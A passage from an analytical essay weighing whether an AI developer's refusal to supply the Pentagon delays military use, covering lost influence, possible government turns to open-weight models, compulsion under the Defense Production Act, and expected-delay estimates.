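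Refusing also gives up whatever influence the company would have had over the use of its model. Suppose that by staying, a developer could prevent a fifth of the harm for two years. That is equivalent to preventing all of it for 4.8 months, so a refusal that delayed all the harm by six months would do slightly better. If staying would prevent half the harm, refusal would have to delay it by twelve months to do as well. If another frontier developer is ready to sign the same day, refusal gains no time, and the case for it rests on its public effects and the company's conscience.

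Those shares are invented, and a developer may not know how much harm it prevents. Strange Loop Canon suspects that Anthropic saw little of what the Pentagon did with Claude, because another company deployed a separate version. OpenAI accepted weaker contractual limits but planned to use its own engineers and safeguards, which could let it see more of how its models are used. If so, Anthropic gave up less influence by leaving than OpenAI would have. But Astral Codex Ten reports that a national security lawyer doubts OpenAI's staff would have a meaningful role in sensitive work.

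A developer that the government still needs can also keep some influence. The NSA kept its contract with Anthropic and reportedly honored the company's limits on surveillance and weapons, according to Cognitive Revolution.

### Will governments turn to open models?

A government that has lost one supplier may want a model that nobody can take away. Refusal could therefore move a sensitive task from a supplier that sets some limits to an open-weight model with none.

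Lambert and Ball discussed how the dispute would affect open models on March 6, just after the designation. Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, expected it to be "profoundly good" for them in the long run. Foreign governments already worried that an American president angry with a country such as Brazil might switch off public services that depended on closed American models. Ball thought the treatment of Anthropic would increase this fear and spread it to American companies. He also called open weights an "insurance policy" for citizens in case a government tried to stop them from using AI to challenge it.

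Lambert was less sure that greater demand would produce better models, because they are expensive to train and hard to make money from. Ai2 had a budget of around $100 million, and he couldn't see any company giving away something that cost a trillion dollars to make. He and Ball considered billionaires, groups of smaller technology companies and sovereign wealth funds as possible funders. Both expected the gap between open and closed models to widen in the near term, and Ball was "fairly bearish" on open models for the next five years.

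By December, American open models were doing better than that discussion suggested. In a later episode of Interconnects, Lambert said Amazon Ergo was closer to the frontier than American open models usually are. But there is no sign that the Pentagon dispute led Amazon to publish it. In November, Lambert (2026) called the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a major setback for American open models. Nvidia has a financial interest in supporting these models because they reduce its dependence on a few large customers who might design their own chips.

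The Pentagon also has reasons other than refusal to want open models. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* suggests that these models could give the Pentagon a wider choice of suppliers and help with cybersecurity and maintenance. So it is hard to tell how much of any new demand for them comes from the dispute. If the dispute did shorten the lag of American open models from six months to four, each later refusal by the closed developers would delay the Pentagon by up to two months less.

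Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, doubts that open models provide much independence. In a piece published by the AI Now Institute (2026), she argues that they offer "rhetorical reassurance" while a few companies still dominate the industry. Her argument applies more to a country that rents its servers from those companies than to one with its own data centers and engineers.

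### Could a government force the company to supply it?

If a government can make the refusing developer hand over its model, the willing supplier's lag no longer matters. In February the Pentagon threatened to do this to Anthropic under the Defense Production Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Officials said they could use the software without the company's agreement.

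Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the government's chances would depend on which of two things it demanded:

- Claude without the contractual limits. The government could argue that this was the same product on different terms, and the Act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Anthropic could answer that the limits were part of its product and that it sold an unrestricted version to nobody. Rozenshtein thought the Act's broad wording arguably favored the government.
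- A Claude retrained to remove its safeguards. This looks more like a new product, and the regulations normally let companies reject orders for things they don't supply. Forced retraining might also violate the company's freedom of speech. In 2015 and 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and a judge in one of the cases refused, although the FBI was relying on a weaker law.

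Refusing the first demand would delay the government only for as long as a court blocked the order. Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to comply under protest, because disobeying carries criminal penalties, and to immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which courts sometimes grant within days. If the court refused, the government would have the model almost at once. Retraining would take longer and need the company's engineers, some of whom might resign. The government might find it easier to modify an open-weight model.

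According to Lawfare, the administration apparently dropped the threat and instead used the supply-chain designation and a government-wide ban, so the courts never had to decide. But a threat can change a company's behavior even if nobody carries it out. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported in September that the Act was due to expire in December, and that experts warned such tools had never been tested against frontier models.

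Taking over a whole company would be more drastic. Strange Loop Canon notes that the United States has nationalized or regulated entire industries, including telephones and railroads. President Truman tried to seize the country's steel mills, but the Supreme Court stopped him in 1952. Ball fears that nationalizing the leading AI companies could be among the most tyrannical acts in American history. He doubts it will happen because he thinks American institutions are too chaotic to carry out their worst ideas.

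The government has the strongest reason to compel supply when refusal works best. Patel considered the government's case against Anthropic weak because officials could have signed a voluntary contract with one of half a dozen competitors. If all of those competitors had refused too, officials could have argued more convincingly that they had no alternative.

The government's ability to compel supply limits how much delay even a united refusal is likely to gain. Suppose a united refusal would normally delay the government by six months, but there is a one-in-three chance that the government compels supply after a month. The expected delay is then a little over four months. If the developers were withholding something that no willing supplier could match for 18 months, the government would have more reason to compel them. If the chance of compulsion after a month rose to two in three, the expected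 delay would be less than seven months.
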